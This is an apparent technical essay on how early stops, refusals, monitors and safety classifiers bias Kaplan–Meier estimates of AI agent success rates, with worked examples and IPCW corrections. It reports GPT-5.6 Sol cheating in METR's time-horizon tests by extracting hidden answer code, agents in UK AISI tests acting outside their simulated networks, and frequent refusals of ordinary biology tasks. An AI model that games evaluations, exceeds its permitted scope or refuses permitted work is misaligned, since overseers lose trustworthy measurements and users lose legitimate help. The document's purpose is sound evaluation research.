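By this measure, Qwen3.5 9B looks as good as Gemma4 31B, though its share of correct answers within the cap is 9 points lower. The measure leaves out unfinished responses, and which ones those are depends on the budget. A small increase in the budget raises A(t) if the share of correct answers among the newly completed ones, h₁/(h₁ + h₂), is higher than among the earlier ones, and lowers A(t) if it is lower.

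For all ten configurations, the fitted hazard of a correct answer rises early and then declines. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and Gemma4 31B, the hazard of an incorrect answer eventually exceeds it on a question with average features. From then on, fewer than half of the new answers to such a question are correct. Accuracy among completed answers falls even though the number of correct answers keeps growing. This may be partly because hard questions take longer, as with the mixed tasks in the previous section.

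The ten invented runs follow the same pattern. Among runs that have ended in a success or a safety stop, the estimated share of successes falls from 100% at step 20 to 66% at step 100, while the success rate rises from 21% to 48%.

Because every response had the same cap and none stopped early, these shares need no survival analysis. CRATER is useful for predicting them on new questions and at any budget up to the cap. With s for the budget as a share of 4,096 tokens, it estimates the hazard of ending k for model m as

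h_k(s) = s × exp(x₁β_k1 + … + x₁₀β_k10 + α_km(s))

The ten features x summarise the question's text, and the β values give their effects on each type of ending. The curve α_km, made up of straight segments, lets each model have its own timing for correct and for incorrect answers.

On the evaluation questions, the predicted probabilities had an average squared error of 0.091, a modest improvement over the 0.100 for a version with constant hazards and no information about the question. At the full cap, the model predicts too few incorrect answers and too many unfinished ones, although it was designed to distinguish between the two.

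### Choosing a model and predicting repeated attempts

Jiang and colleagues tested whether these predictions could save money by using them to choose one of ten models and one of eight token budgets for each question in advance. The router scores each of the 80 combinations by subtracting a penalty for the expected cost from the predicted chance of a correct answer. The expected number of tokens is a restricted mean, with the budget as its limit.

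The baseline was sending every question to Gemma4 31B at the full cap. Prices were hypothetical and depended mainly on how many parameters a model uses per token.

| Method | Correct | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B for every question | 97.30% | – |
| Fixed mix of models, ignoring the question | 96.42% | 20.4% |
| Results on the 20 most similar training questions | 96.41% | 44.0% |
| CRATER, using the full text representation | 96.42% | 53.4% |

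CRATER costs about 17% less than the method based on similar questions, for the same share of correct answers. Much of this saving depends on the assumed prices, which make Gemma4 31B about eleven times as expensive per token as the cheaper Qwen3.6 model. When all models had the same base price, the saving fell to between 6% and 12%, and CRATER lost more correct answers than the researchers had allowed. Most of the chosen options kept the full cap, so the experiment gives little evidence that choosing a budget helps.

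The other application is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. At 512 tokens, CRATER's average prediction for a single attempt was 0.40, close to the observed 0.39. But putting its predictions into this formula gave a pass@10 of 0.90, while the observed value was 0.51.

The formula fails because the true chance of success varies more between questions than the predictions do. If every question had a 40% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would almost always be enough, but if the model always solved 40% of the questions and never solved the others, pass@10 would be only 0.40. Jiang and colleagues correct for this by assuming that each question's true chance varies around an adjusted prediction according to a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over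 values between 0 and 1. This brings the prediction at 512 tokens to 0.52.

Across six budgets and up to ten attempts, the corrected predictions were off by 0.009 on average. When constant hazards replaced CRATER's curves, the average error with the same correction was 0.064, so modelling the timing helps here. At the full 4,096 tokens, however, the constant-hazard version came closer to the observed pass@10.

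### Hard failures as infinite time in PhAIL

Some researchers keep the Kaplan–Meier estimator and encode failures in the times instead. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four AI models that control a robot arm to move spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another. Each episode includes several operations, one per item, and each operation is timed from one successful placement to the next.

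An operation counts as a hard failure if the item lands outside the workspace or stays where the robot dropped it, or if the operator triggers a safety stop. Arkhangelskiy gives these operations a time of T = ∞. If the episode runs out of time, the last operation is censored, because the robot might have placed the item given more time.

The main score is the average time a human needs when operating the same arm by remote control, divided by the model's average time. Both averages are restricted means with a limit of 240 seconds, so a hard failure counts as 240 seconds. The best two models, OpenPI and GR00T, score 13.8% and 13.3%, so they take roughly seven times as long as the human. OpenPI doesn't lead on every measure. GR00T has the highest success rate at 30 seconds, and a third model, ACT, most often beats the human's time in randomly chosen pairs of operations.

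Setting T = ∞ is much better than censoring hard failures, which would credit the robot with placing items that it had thrown on the floor. Without other censoring, it gives the same success rate as cumulative incidence. With censoring, the two differ slightly, as the ten invented runs show. If the two safety stops get T = ∞, they stay in the at-risk set to the end. Six runs are then at risk at step 35 instead of five, and five at step 60 instead of three, so the estimate is

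1 − 9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.475

This is a little below 0.4825 because a stopped run, which can no longer crash, keeps its full weight while crashes remove some of the runs still going. Fine and Gray's regression method also keeps competing events in the at-risk set, but "with appropriate weighting", as *Peritoneal Dialysis in Acute Kidney Injury* notes. Run 4 stopped at step 25, and at step 30 one of the six runs still going crashed. Reducing run 4's weight to 5/6 from then on gives exactly 0.4825.

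In PhAIL, the error is probably small early in the curve, because only 3.5% to 5.7% of operations end with an item lost outside the workspace. It could grow later, when few operations are still running and all the hard failures remain in the at-risk set.

Arkhangelskiy also interprets the gap between the end of the success curve and 1 as the rate of hard failures. This is true only if every other operation would have succeeded within the observed times. For the ten runs, the gap would be 0.525, though safety stops ended only two of them. The rest comes mostly from the two runs that reached the cap. Readers therefore can't tell slow operations from failed ones from the curve alone, and need the separate failure counts. However, the paper gives the rate of safety stops for the weakest model, SmolVLA, as 18.6% in one place and 12.2% in another.

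### The last operation in an episode

Censoring the timeouts raises a more serious problem, because the time limit applies to the whole episode and the last operation gets only the time left over from the earlier ones. If a robot is slow throughout an episode, its last operation has little time left and would also have taken longer than usual. The censoring is then informative, even though the evaluator fixed the limit in advance.

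Suppose each episode has four items and a limit of 120 seconds. In half of the episodes, the robot needs 20 seconds per item and places all four. In the other half, it needs 55 seconds per item, places two, and has worked on the third for 10 seconds when time runs out. One episode of each kind gives four times of 20 seconds, two of 55 seconds and one censored at 10 seconds. At 20 seconds, six items are at risk and four are placed, so Kaplan–Meier estimates that the robot places 67% of items within 20 seconds, when the true share is 50%.

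Some of this error comes from the third item in the slow episode. The estimator assigns it the same two-thirds chance of success by 20 seconds as the other operations, although it would have taken 55 seconds. The rest comes from the fourth item, which isn't in the data because the robot never started it.

PhAIL meets both conditions for this bias. The correlation between operation times in the same episode is 0.66 to 0.71, and between 64% and 89% of the models' episodes end in a timeout. The bias makes robots look faster than they are, and it probably favours slow models most, because they run out of time more often. The human needs about 2.7 seconds per item, with 30 seconds allowed, so the bias should barely affect the human's times. The true gap between human and robot may therefore be larger than sevenfold.

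Arkhangelskiy calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes, so the widths of the intervals account for the correlation, but the bias remains. A simple check is to estimate the curve from only the first operation of each episode. All first operations have the same full time limit, and in the invented example they give the correct 50%. This discards more than three quarters of the placements, and first operations may not be typical, since a full bin could be easier or harder to pick from than a nearly empty one.

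## When the reason for stopping biases the estimate

PhAIL shows that even a limit fixed in advance can bias the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The reason runs stopped determines whether they had the same prospects as the runs that continued.

### Independent censoring, stated exactly

In its simplest form, independent censoring means that knowing a run's stopping time C would tell you nothing about its success time T:

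P(T ≤ t and C ≤ s) = P(T ≤ t) × P(C ≤ s) for all t and s

It follows that a run that stopped at step s had the same chance of succeeding by any later step t as all runs that had not succeeded by step s:

P(T ≤ t | stopped at s) = P(T ≤ t | T > s)

*Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) gives the same condition for patients: those censored at time t are representative of everyone still at risk at that time.

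Kaplan–Meier compares an interrupted run with other runs that reached the same step, not with fresh runs. Random crashes don't bias the estimate because, at any given step, they are equally likely to hit any run still going. They do bias the score an evaluator gets by dropping crashed runs.

Kaplan–Meier needs slightly less than full independence. *On the assumption of independent right censoring* (Overgaard and Hansen, 2019) shows that the estimate approaches the true curve as the number of runs grows if and only if, at every step, the hazard among runs still under observation equals the hazard among all runs that would still be without success had none been stopped. Suppose that half of 100 runs would succeed at step 50 and the rest never would. Ten runs stop at step 10, all of which would have succeeded, and ten stop at step 20, none of which would have. Neither group is representative,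 but the errors cancel. Of the 80 runs left at step 50, 40 succeed, so the estimate is the correct 50%. Evaluators can't count on errors cancelling, so in practice they have to argue for full independence.

A more realistic version of the assumption allows for recorded features X, such as the task, the model and the harness:

P(T ≤ t and C ≤ s | X) = P(T ≤ t | X) × P(C ≤ s | X)

Stops can now be more common on hard tasks, as long as they are unrelated to success among runs of the same task. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) relies on this condition to estimate how many responses a language model gives to a prompt before one is unsafe. The researchers can set a different limit on the number of responses for each prompt, but they can't change a limit after seeing the responses.

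Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, add the condition that the stopping of a run must give no information about its outcome beyond what is in the log up to that point. This condition alone would allow an evaluator to stop runs that are going badly, if the decision uses only what is in the log.

As with tasks that have different caps, independence within each task doesn't justify a single pooled curve.

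### One hundred runs with a known answer

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, each capped at 100 steps. If none is interrupted before the cap, 50 promising runs will succeed at step 50 and the other 50, which are hopeless, will never succeed, so the true success rate is 0.50.

Suppose 100 runs reach step 40, and 50 of them would succeed at step 50 if nothing stopped them. If a safety filter stops 25 of those 50 at step 40, 75 runs are at risk at step 50 and 25 succeed, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the success probability is 25/75, or 0.33. If crashes instead stop 25 of the runs that would not have succeeded, 75 runs are again at risk but 50 succeed, and the estimate is 0.67. A power cut that stops 25 runs of each kind leaves the estimate at the correct value, 0.50.

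| What happens at step 40 | At risk at step 50 | Successes | Kaplan–Meier | Stops counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops 25 promising runs | 75 | 25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Crashes stop 25 hopeless runs | 75 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Power cut stops 25 of each | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the second case, counting the stopped runs as failures gives exactly the right answer, while Kaplan–Meier is 17 points too high.

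More runs would not remove the bias. With the safety filter, the 95% log-log interval is 0.24 to 0.45, which already excludes the true value. With 10,000 runs, the interval would narrow around 0.33.

### Which way the bias goes

At any step, some of the runs without success are still under observation and others have already stopped. Let w be the share still under observation, h_obs their hazard, and h_stop the hazard that the stopped runs would have had if they had continued. The hazard among all of these runs is then

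h_all = w × h_obs + (1 − w) × h_stop

Kaplan–Meier uses h_obs where it should use h_all. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, describe the difference with the ratio ρ = h_stop / h_obs. Substituting it gives

h_all = h_obs × (1 + (1 − w)(ρ − 1))

If ρ is 1 at every step, the two hazards are equal and the estimate is correct. Kaplan–Meier underestimates success if ρ is above 1 throughout, because the observed hazard is too low, and overestimates it if ρ is below 1 throughout. In the safety-filter example, w is 0.75, h_obs is 1/3 and ρ is 3, so h_all is 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.50, the correct value. In the crash example, ρ is 0 and h_all is 2/3 × 0.75, which is also 0.50.

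So the estimated success rate is too low if the stopped runs would soon have succeeded, and too high if they would not have succeeded. But if the stopped runs would all have succeeded later than the others, ρ starts below 1 and rises above it, and the estimate can be too high at a short budget and too low at a long one.

For the ten invented runs, Kaplan–Meier gives a success rate of 0.58 with runs 4 and 7, which the safety filter stopped, treated as censored. This estimate is too low if the filter stopped them because they were close to succeeding, and too high if they were stuck.

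The bias can't exceed the share of runs that stopped early. Both the true success rate for a set of runs and the Kaplan–Meier estimate lie between the score that counts early stops as failures and the score that counts them as successes, and these two scores differ by that share.

The bias is often much smaller. Slud and Rubinstein calculated what Kaplan–Meier would give for five equally large groups with hazards of success in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5. For agents, these groups could be five types of task. Within each group, stops are unrelated to success. The groups that succeed fastest have the most stops in one version and the fewest in the other. In both, stops end more than 60% of runs before they succeed.

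| True success rate | Estimate if fast groups have most stops | Estimate if slow groups have most stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Slud and Rubinstein concluded that this kind of bias becomes noticeable only when censoring is heavy and stops are strongly related to outcomes. In data on 167 men with prostate cancer, the Kaplan–Meier estimate differed by at most 0.006 from one that adjusted for eight recorded characteristics. This is reassuring about stops that depend on the type of task, but less so about a filter that reacts to what the agent is doing in a particular run, because adjusting for recorded characteristics can't reveal that kind of dependence.

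### Caps and shared budgets

To judge whether stops are informative, readers need to know what caused them, and few evaluations report this. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) examined 102 agent-safety evaluations published since January 2025. Of these, 79 grouped runs that used up their budget with failures. None of the 102 reported everything needed to estimate how the risk of each ending changes over a run.

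A cap fixed in advance is the safest reason for a run to stop. Raghu and colleagues give fixed step and compute budgets as examples that satisfy their independence condition. Bouke emphasizes that the limit comes from the design of the test rather than the course of the run. Estimates up to the cap are then valid even if the agent knows about the cap and plans around it, though they may not apply to a different cap.

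A cap on run length is the same for every run only in the unit used to set it. Suppose an evaluator limits runs to four hours but analyses them by number of steps. Runs with slow commands complete fewer steps before the limit. If slow commands are a sign of trouble, such as a program stuck in a loop, the limit censors runs that were less likely to succeed, and the estimated success rate by a given step is too high.

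*DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get the software behind research papers running, and it limits both time and steps. Across five models, 13 of the 65 runs that hit the time limit had solved the task by then, compared with 2 of the 29 that hit the step limit. This suggests that the two limits stop different kinds of runs, though almost half of the runs that hit the step limit came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The counts also cover only work done before the limit, so they don't measure how likely the runs were to succeed if they had continued.

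Independence is harder to judge when a team runs many tasks at once until a shared token budget is gone. With hundreds of runs in random order, no single run much affects when the tokens run out, so the stops are close to independent. If there are only three runs, though, a long one is part of the reason the budget ran out. And if the team starts with the easy tasks, the budget will run out on the hard ones, so independence can hold at best among runs of the same task.

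Lotan and colleagues share a budget across a stream of tasks without creating this problem. They keep a running account of how much budget earlier tasks were expected to use, and carry any unused allowance over to later ones. They use this account and past results to calculate the probability of giving the next run enough budget to reach its predicted limit, then make a fresh random draw to decide whether it gets that much. The amount can therefore depend on earlier tasks but not on the agent's later progress in the run. They assume independence conditional on this history because, as in PhAIL, a series of slow tasks may leave less budget for later tasks that are also slow.

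### Giving up on unpromising runs

An evaluator who stops runs that look hopeless creates the second case in the 100-run example. Raghu and colleagues give the same example of how the assumption fails, in which a monitor stops a run because it seems likely to fail. The estimate is then too high, and the better the evaluator's judgement, the larger the error. An evaluator with perfect judgement stops only runs that would have failed, so counting them all as failures would be correct. If the evaluator's judgement is no better than chance, the stops are effectively random and Kaplan–Meier works well.

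Choosing which runs to extend can also bias the estimate. UK AISI plotted how many steps of a simulated attack on a company network different models completed for a given number of tokens. For three older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, it averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. The later part of such a curve is comparable with the earlier part only if the choice of longer runs did not depend on how the runs were going. Extending only the runs that were going well would make a larger token budget look more useful than it is.

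If an evaluator has to abandon runs to save money, choosing them by a written rule based on logged scores is better than choosing them on a hunch, because the log then contains the information needed to correct the estimate by weighting.

### Anthropic's experiment with memory limits

An agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment with limited memory. If the agent exceeds the limit, the system can kill the container and end the run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting, called 1x, killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. The loosest had no limit.

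| Change in the limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1x to 3x | 5.8% to 2.1% | no detectable gain (p = 0.40) |
| From 3x to no limit | 2.1% to 0.5% | up by almost 4 points |

Between 1x and 3x, infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 percentage points, but success didn't clearly rise. Anthropic concluded that most of the killed runs would have failed anyway, and reported that agents in these runs weren't on the way to a correct solution when they hit the memory limit. If so, ρ is below 1, so treating the kills as independent censoring would overestimate success. Counting them as failures would be nearly right.

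The success rates alone are weaker evidence for this than they look. If half of the 3.7% had gone on to succeed, the gain would have been about 1.9 points. The observed scores in this range varied by just under 2 points, which Anthropic attributes to noise. The result is therefore compatible both with no gain and with roughly the gain expected under independent censoring for an agent that passes half its runs. Anthropic's conclusion depends mainly on what its researchers saw in individual runs.

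The possible bias is modest but large enough to affect a ranking. If none of the interrupted 5.8% would have succeeded, dropping them would turn a true success rate of 50% into an estimate of about 53%. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the resource settings are documented and matched.

Beyond 3x, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every run that avoided an infrastructure error had succeeded, those runs would account for less than half of the gain. The rest must come from runs that would not have ended in an infrastructure error under the 3x limit. With more memory, agents could install large software packages or run demanding tests, and some of these approaches worked, so the limit had also changed which approaches could solve a task.

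Correcting for censoring cannot recover the success rate without a memory limit from runs that had a tight one, because the limit changes how long it takes to succeed. An evaluator has to choose the memory limit for which to estimate the success rate, just as with the step limit.

The direction of the bias can also differ between tasks. On the bn-fit-modify task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the agent writes any solution code. A run killed at this point may have had a good chance of success, unlike most of the runs Anthropic describes.

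The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software repair tasks need less memory. Increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten runs each.

### Provider outages

When the company that hosts a model has an outage, every run using it stops, whatever the agent is doing. So outages are the least worrying kind of accidental stop, at least if the evaluator runs the tasks in random order. If the hard tasks always run on weekday afternoons, when traffic is heavy, outages will interrupt them more often than other tasks.

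Slow connections can affect runs without stopping them. Anthropic noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the connection to the model, but it hasn't measured the effect. Spreading each task's runs over several days and times would reduce the problem.

Some errors that look like outages are caused by the agent. For example, a provider may reject a request because the conversation has grown too long. This is most likely to happen to an agent that has been repeating itself without making progress, so censoring these runs would make the estimated success rate too high. These errors need to be logged separately from outages.

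### Safety classifiers and refusals

A safety classifier is a separate system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic says its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are meant to catch, among other things, requests to build exploits and malware. An agent that finds a weakness in its target can go on to write an exploit and get blocked, while an agent that finds none may never get that far. The classifier then stops the promising runs, as in the first case of the 100-run example. As a result, Kaplan–Meier underestimates what the agent could do without the classifier, which is a worse error than overestimating it when the test is for dangerous capabilities.

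Classifiers can also react to the subject of a task rather than to progress on it. In September 2026 the biology data company LatchBio ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks and recorded many refusals across 10,552 runs. Tasks about pathogens almost always ended in refusal, while tasks about zebrafish or mice never did. Most refusals on biosecurity tasks came almost at once, but on the other benchmarks most came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. In 40% of these later refusals, the model had opened a data file in a format common in single-cell biology.

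For the immediate refusals, censoring within a task may well be independent, since only the prompt can have caused the stop. But independence doesn't help if every run of the task stops, because no runs are left to represent the stopped ones. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. The later refusals are a bigger problem because they may depend on how far the agent gets and which files it opens.

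Whether a model refuses depends on the harness as well as the task. On one benchmark, LatchBio found that the model refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. With Claude Opus 5, refusals were more frequent in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. Dropping refused runs before comparing two harnesses could therefore leave each with a different mixture of tasks.

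DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports similar difficulties with the earlier Claude Fable 5. On Agents' Last Exam, safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, and some runs switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The lower rate may reflect the weaker model rather than harder tasks, since Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% of tasks when it worked alone on the benchmark. Fable 5 might have done about as well on the affected tasks as on the others, but the comparison between 17.6% and 15.8% is rough because Fable 5 had already done part of the work on some of the affected tasks.

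Evaluators can miss these stops. Inspect normally still scores a run that ends in a refusal, and the run gets a zero that UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". The output also contains a separate stop reason and often a category such as "cyber" or "bio", so an evaluator who keeps these fields can decide later how to treat the run. But if a substitute model completes the request, the category of the original refusal is lost.

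When the model itself refuses, rather than a classifier stopping the run, the direction of the bias is unpredictable. The model may refuse because it has understood the task well enough to recognise that it is harmful, which would make the run one of the more promising ones, or because it is stuck. For many questions, it is better to treat a refusal as a competing event, but this doesn't show how often the model would succeed if it were willing to continue.

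The most direct solution is to turn the safeguards off, which removes one source of informative censoring. UK AISI did this when it compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs in total. OpenAI confirmed that disabling the classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol was meant to measure the model's underlying capability. OpenAI also gave METR (2026) access to a "railfree" version of the same model, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

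### Human intervention

In UK AISI's tests, the agents also had internet access, and some acted outside the simulated networks. OpenAI reports 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. According to IT Brief UK, the institute contained the incident within about an hour and halted related evaluations.

If a person suspends a whole evaluation because one agent has started attacking a real system, the end of that agent's run is clearly related to what the agent was doing and perhaps to how capable it is. The other runs, which end only because of the suspension, are more like runs cut off by an outage. If the log marks all of them as "stopped by operator", an analyst can't use it to tell the two kinds apart.

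People also stop runs because the agent keeps repeating the same failed command. Censoring those runs would make the estimated success rate too high, while censoring runs stopped for dangerous progress would make it too low. If both kinds occur, the errors may partly cancel, but the number of interventions isn't enough to tell by how much.

Such stops may become more common. SecurityBrief UK reports that UK AISI is adding real-time monitoring to flag or stop actions outside the permitted scope. OpenAI monitors all agentic uses of its Astra model, including evaluations, and its monitors trigger a security response that can interrupt high-risk activity. Bouke distinguishes monitors that only observe a run from monitors that stop it, which compete with the run's other possible endings. For estimating capability, it's better to flag a suspicious action and let the run continue, which is an option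 in a sealed sandbox but not when the agent has reached somebody else's computer.

### METR's runs with cheating

Excluding finished runs because of how they went can bias an estimate, just as informative censoring can. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. These runs had not been interrupted, so METR knew how they ended, but it had to decide how to interpret the results.

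| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on them as it did on comparable runs. If it cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, the discarded runs are mostly ones it would have failed, and the estimate of 71 hours is too high. If it cheats because the shortcut is easier than an honest solution it could also have found, METR's standard method of counting these runs as failures gives an estimate that is too low.

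Discarding runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of others. A version of the test in which cheating is impossible would measure the model's ability more directly than any rule for scoring the existing runs.

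### Why the data can't show whether stopping was informative

No statistical test can establish whether censoring is independent using only the observed times and the flags for which runs succeeded. For example, if 25 of 100 runs are interrupted at step 40, 25 succeed at step 50 and 50 reach the cap at step 100, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the success rate is 0.33. The true rate depends on what the interrupted runs would have done, which the data don't show.

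| If the 25 stopped runs had continued | True success rate | Kaplan–Meier |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| One third succeed | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| None succeed | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The first row is the example with the safety filter. An evaluator would see exactly the same times and flags in all three cases, so no calculation based on them could tell the cases apart. A thousand times as many runs would make the three observed counts more precise but still wouldn't determine which of the true success rates in the table is correct.

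Tsiatis proved in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (1975) that a model with independent causes of death can exactly reproduce any observed pattern of deaths. Similarly, a model that assumes independent censoring can perfectly fit any set of times and censoring flags from agent runs, even if the evaluator stopped only hopeless runs. A good fit is therefore no evidence that censoring was independent.

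Tsiatis gave an example with two related causes of death, which works equally well with success and stopping. Suppose that

P(T > t and C > s) = exp(−0.1t − 0.2s − 0.02ts)

Setting s to 0 gives the true survival function, exp(−0.1t), so 63% of runs would succeed by time 10 if nothing stopped them. The last term links T and C. Runs with a late stopping time tend to succeed earlier, so the runs still under observation at time t have a hazard of 0.1 + 0.02t instead of 0.1. The Kaplan–Meier estimate approaches exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), or 86% success by time 10. This is too high because the stops remove runs with poor prospects, as the direction rule predicts.

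Recorded features of the runs can partly help. If stops are much more common on hard tasks, the evaluator can see that independence fails for the pooled data and estimate a separate curve for each task. But the same problem remains within each task, because those times and flags also fit a model in which stopping is independent. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which such features make the true distribution identifiable. These results apply to proportional hazards and accelerated failure time models, so they depend on assumptions about how the features affect the times.

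Evidence from outside the original runs is more convincing. Anthropic learned more about its killed runs by loosening the memory limit and looking at what the agents had been doing. No such evidence exists for the ten invented runs, and their estimate of 0.58 would be the same whether the safety filter had stopped the agent when it was doing well or when it was doing badly.

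## Correcting for stops that are related to success

An evaluator can't tell from the times and flags of a set of runs whether stopping was informative, so a correction requires other information. The log often records what the agent was doing before each stop. If it doesn't, the evaluator can calculate how much different assumptions about the stopped runs would change the result, or resume some of those runs and see how they end.

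### Weighting successes by their chance of escaping interruption

*Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting* (IPCW) counts an observed success more heavily the less likely it was to escape interruption. If only half of the runs get past step 40, each later success counts as two. Let K(t) be the probability that no interruption would stop a run in its first t steps. With n runs, the estimated success rate is

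F(t) = (1/n) × sum of 1/K over all successes up to time t

where K has its value from just before each success. The Kaplan–Meier method can estimate K if the evaluator swaps the roles of the two endings, so that early stops are the events and a success takes a run out of the at-risk set. For the ten invented runs, this gives:

| Step of the stop | Runs still going | Share that continue | K after the stop |
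|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.889 |
| 25 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.762 |
| 30 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.635 |
| 40 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.476 |

The successes came at steps 12, 20, 35 and 60, so their weights are 1, 1.125, 1.575 and 2.1. These are the weights from Efron's redistribution algorithm, so the estimate is again 0.58.

Strawderman and Baer prove in *On the Role of Volterra Integral Equations* (2023) that the two methods always agree when K depends only on time, so weighting by itself does not correct for stops that are related to success. They also show that Efron's 1967 algorithm already contained IPCW, which statisticians usually credit to a 1992 paper by Robins and Rotnitzky.

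They also warn about the common shortcut of swapping the flags in the data and running ordinary Kaplan–Meier software to get K. If a success and a crash fall on the same step, the software wrongly counts the successful run among those the crash could have stopped. With ten runs at risk, one success and one crash, the chance of escaping the crash is 8/9, but the shortcut gives 9/10. Such ties are common when time is counted in whole steps. A safer way to get K is to divide the share of runs still going by S(t). After step 40, for example, three of the ten runs are still going and S is 0.63, so K is 0.3/0.63, or 0.476.

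### Adding what the log records

Weighting becomes useful when K differs between runs. In the earlier example of 100 runs, a safety filter stopped 25 of the 50 promising runs at step 40, and the other 25 succeeded at step 50. Suppose the log shows progress by step 30, such as a first passing test, in exactly the 50 promising runs, and the filter stopped a random half of them.

Without the log, every run seems to have a 75% chance of getting past step 40. Each success then counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the estimate is 0.33, as with Kaplan–Meier. With the log, this chance, K, is 0.5 for runs that show progress and 1 for the rest. Each of the 25 successes now counts as 1/0.5, or 2, which gives 50 successes in 100 runs, the correct rate of 0.50.

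Separate Kaplan–Meier curves for runs with and without progress would give the same answer here. But an agent can make progress by step 30 and lose it by step 60, and its run then fits neither group. Weighting can handle such changes. *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial* (Robins and Finkelstein, 2000) uses it to adjust for prognostic factors that doctors recorded repeatedly during a trial. *Estimating the marginal survival function in the presence of time dependent covariates* (Satten, Datta and Robins, 2001) recalculates the weights at each event time and then computes a Kaplan–Meier curve from the weighted data.

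Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, describe a procedure for patients who depart from their assigned treatment. For agents, it would look like this:

1. Make a table with one row for each step of each run. Include what the log had recorded by then, and mark the row in which an early stop ended the run.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the marks from the logged features and the step number.
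3. For each run, multiply the predicted chances of getting through each step without interruption. The product is that run's K.
4. At each success time, divide the total weight of the successes by the total weight of the at-risk runs, with 1/K as the weight. Use these fractions in the Kaplan–Meier formula.

At step 50 in the example, the at-risk set contains 25 runs with weight 2 and 50 runs with weight 1. The successes have a total weight of 50 out of 100, so the estimate is 0.50.

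*Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* warns that large weights can make confidence intervals wide. A common remedy is *stabilised* weights, which replace the 1 in 1/K with the chance of not being interrupted given only the time. In the example, that chance is 0.75, so the weights become 1.5 and 0.75. Stabilising can help in a weighted regression, but it leaves a single success curve unchanged, because the 0.75 cancels when the evaluator divides one total by the other.

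### When weighting works

The log has to contain everything that affected both whether a run was stopped and whether it would have succeeded. As Xuan and colleagues point out, no statistical test can confirm that it does. Suppose that only 40 of the 50 runs with progress would succeed, and that the filter depends on something missing from the log, so that all 25 runs it stops are among those 40. Of the 25 runs with progress that continue, 15 succeed. Counting each of these 25 runs twice gives an estimated success rate of 0.30. The true rate is 0.40 and Kaplan–Meier gives 0.20, so weighting removes half of the error.

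Weighting usually still helps when the log is incomplete. In simulations by Xuan and colleagues, it did better than treating the stops as independent in most scenarios, even with an imperfect choice of features. The exception was an unusual case in which two causes of stopping biased the result in opposite directions and the errors cancelled. Something similar could happen if operators stop runs stuck in loops while a filter stops runs close to a working exploit. If the log records only the loops, adjusting for them could make the estimate worse.

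The log also has to record features often enough. If it records progress only every 50 steps, it can't be used to explain a stop at step 40.

The other requirement, called *positivity*, is that every kind of run has some chance of finishing without interruption. If the filter had stopped all 50 runs with progress, no successes would remain to be weighted and the estimate would be 0. If one of the 50 had finished, it would have a weight of 50, and the estimate would be 0.50 if that run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Davidov and colleagues know the weights exactly because they set their limits at random, and they design the limits so that no weight exceeds a fixed maximum.

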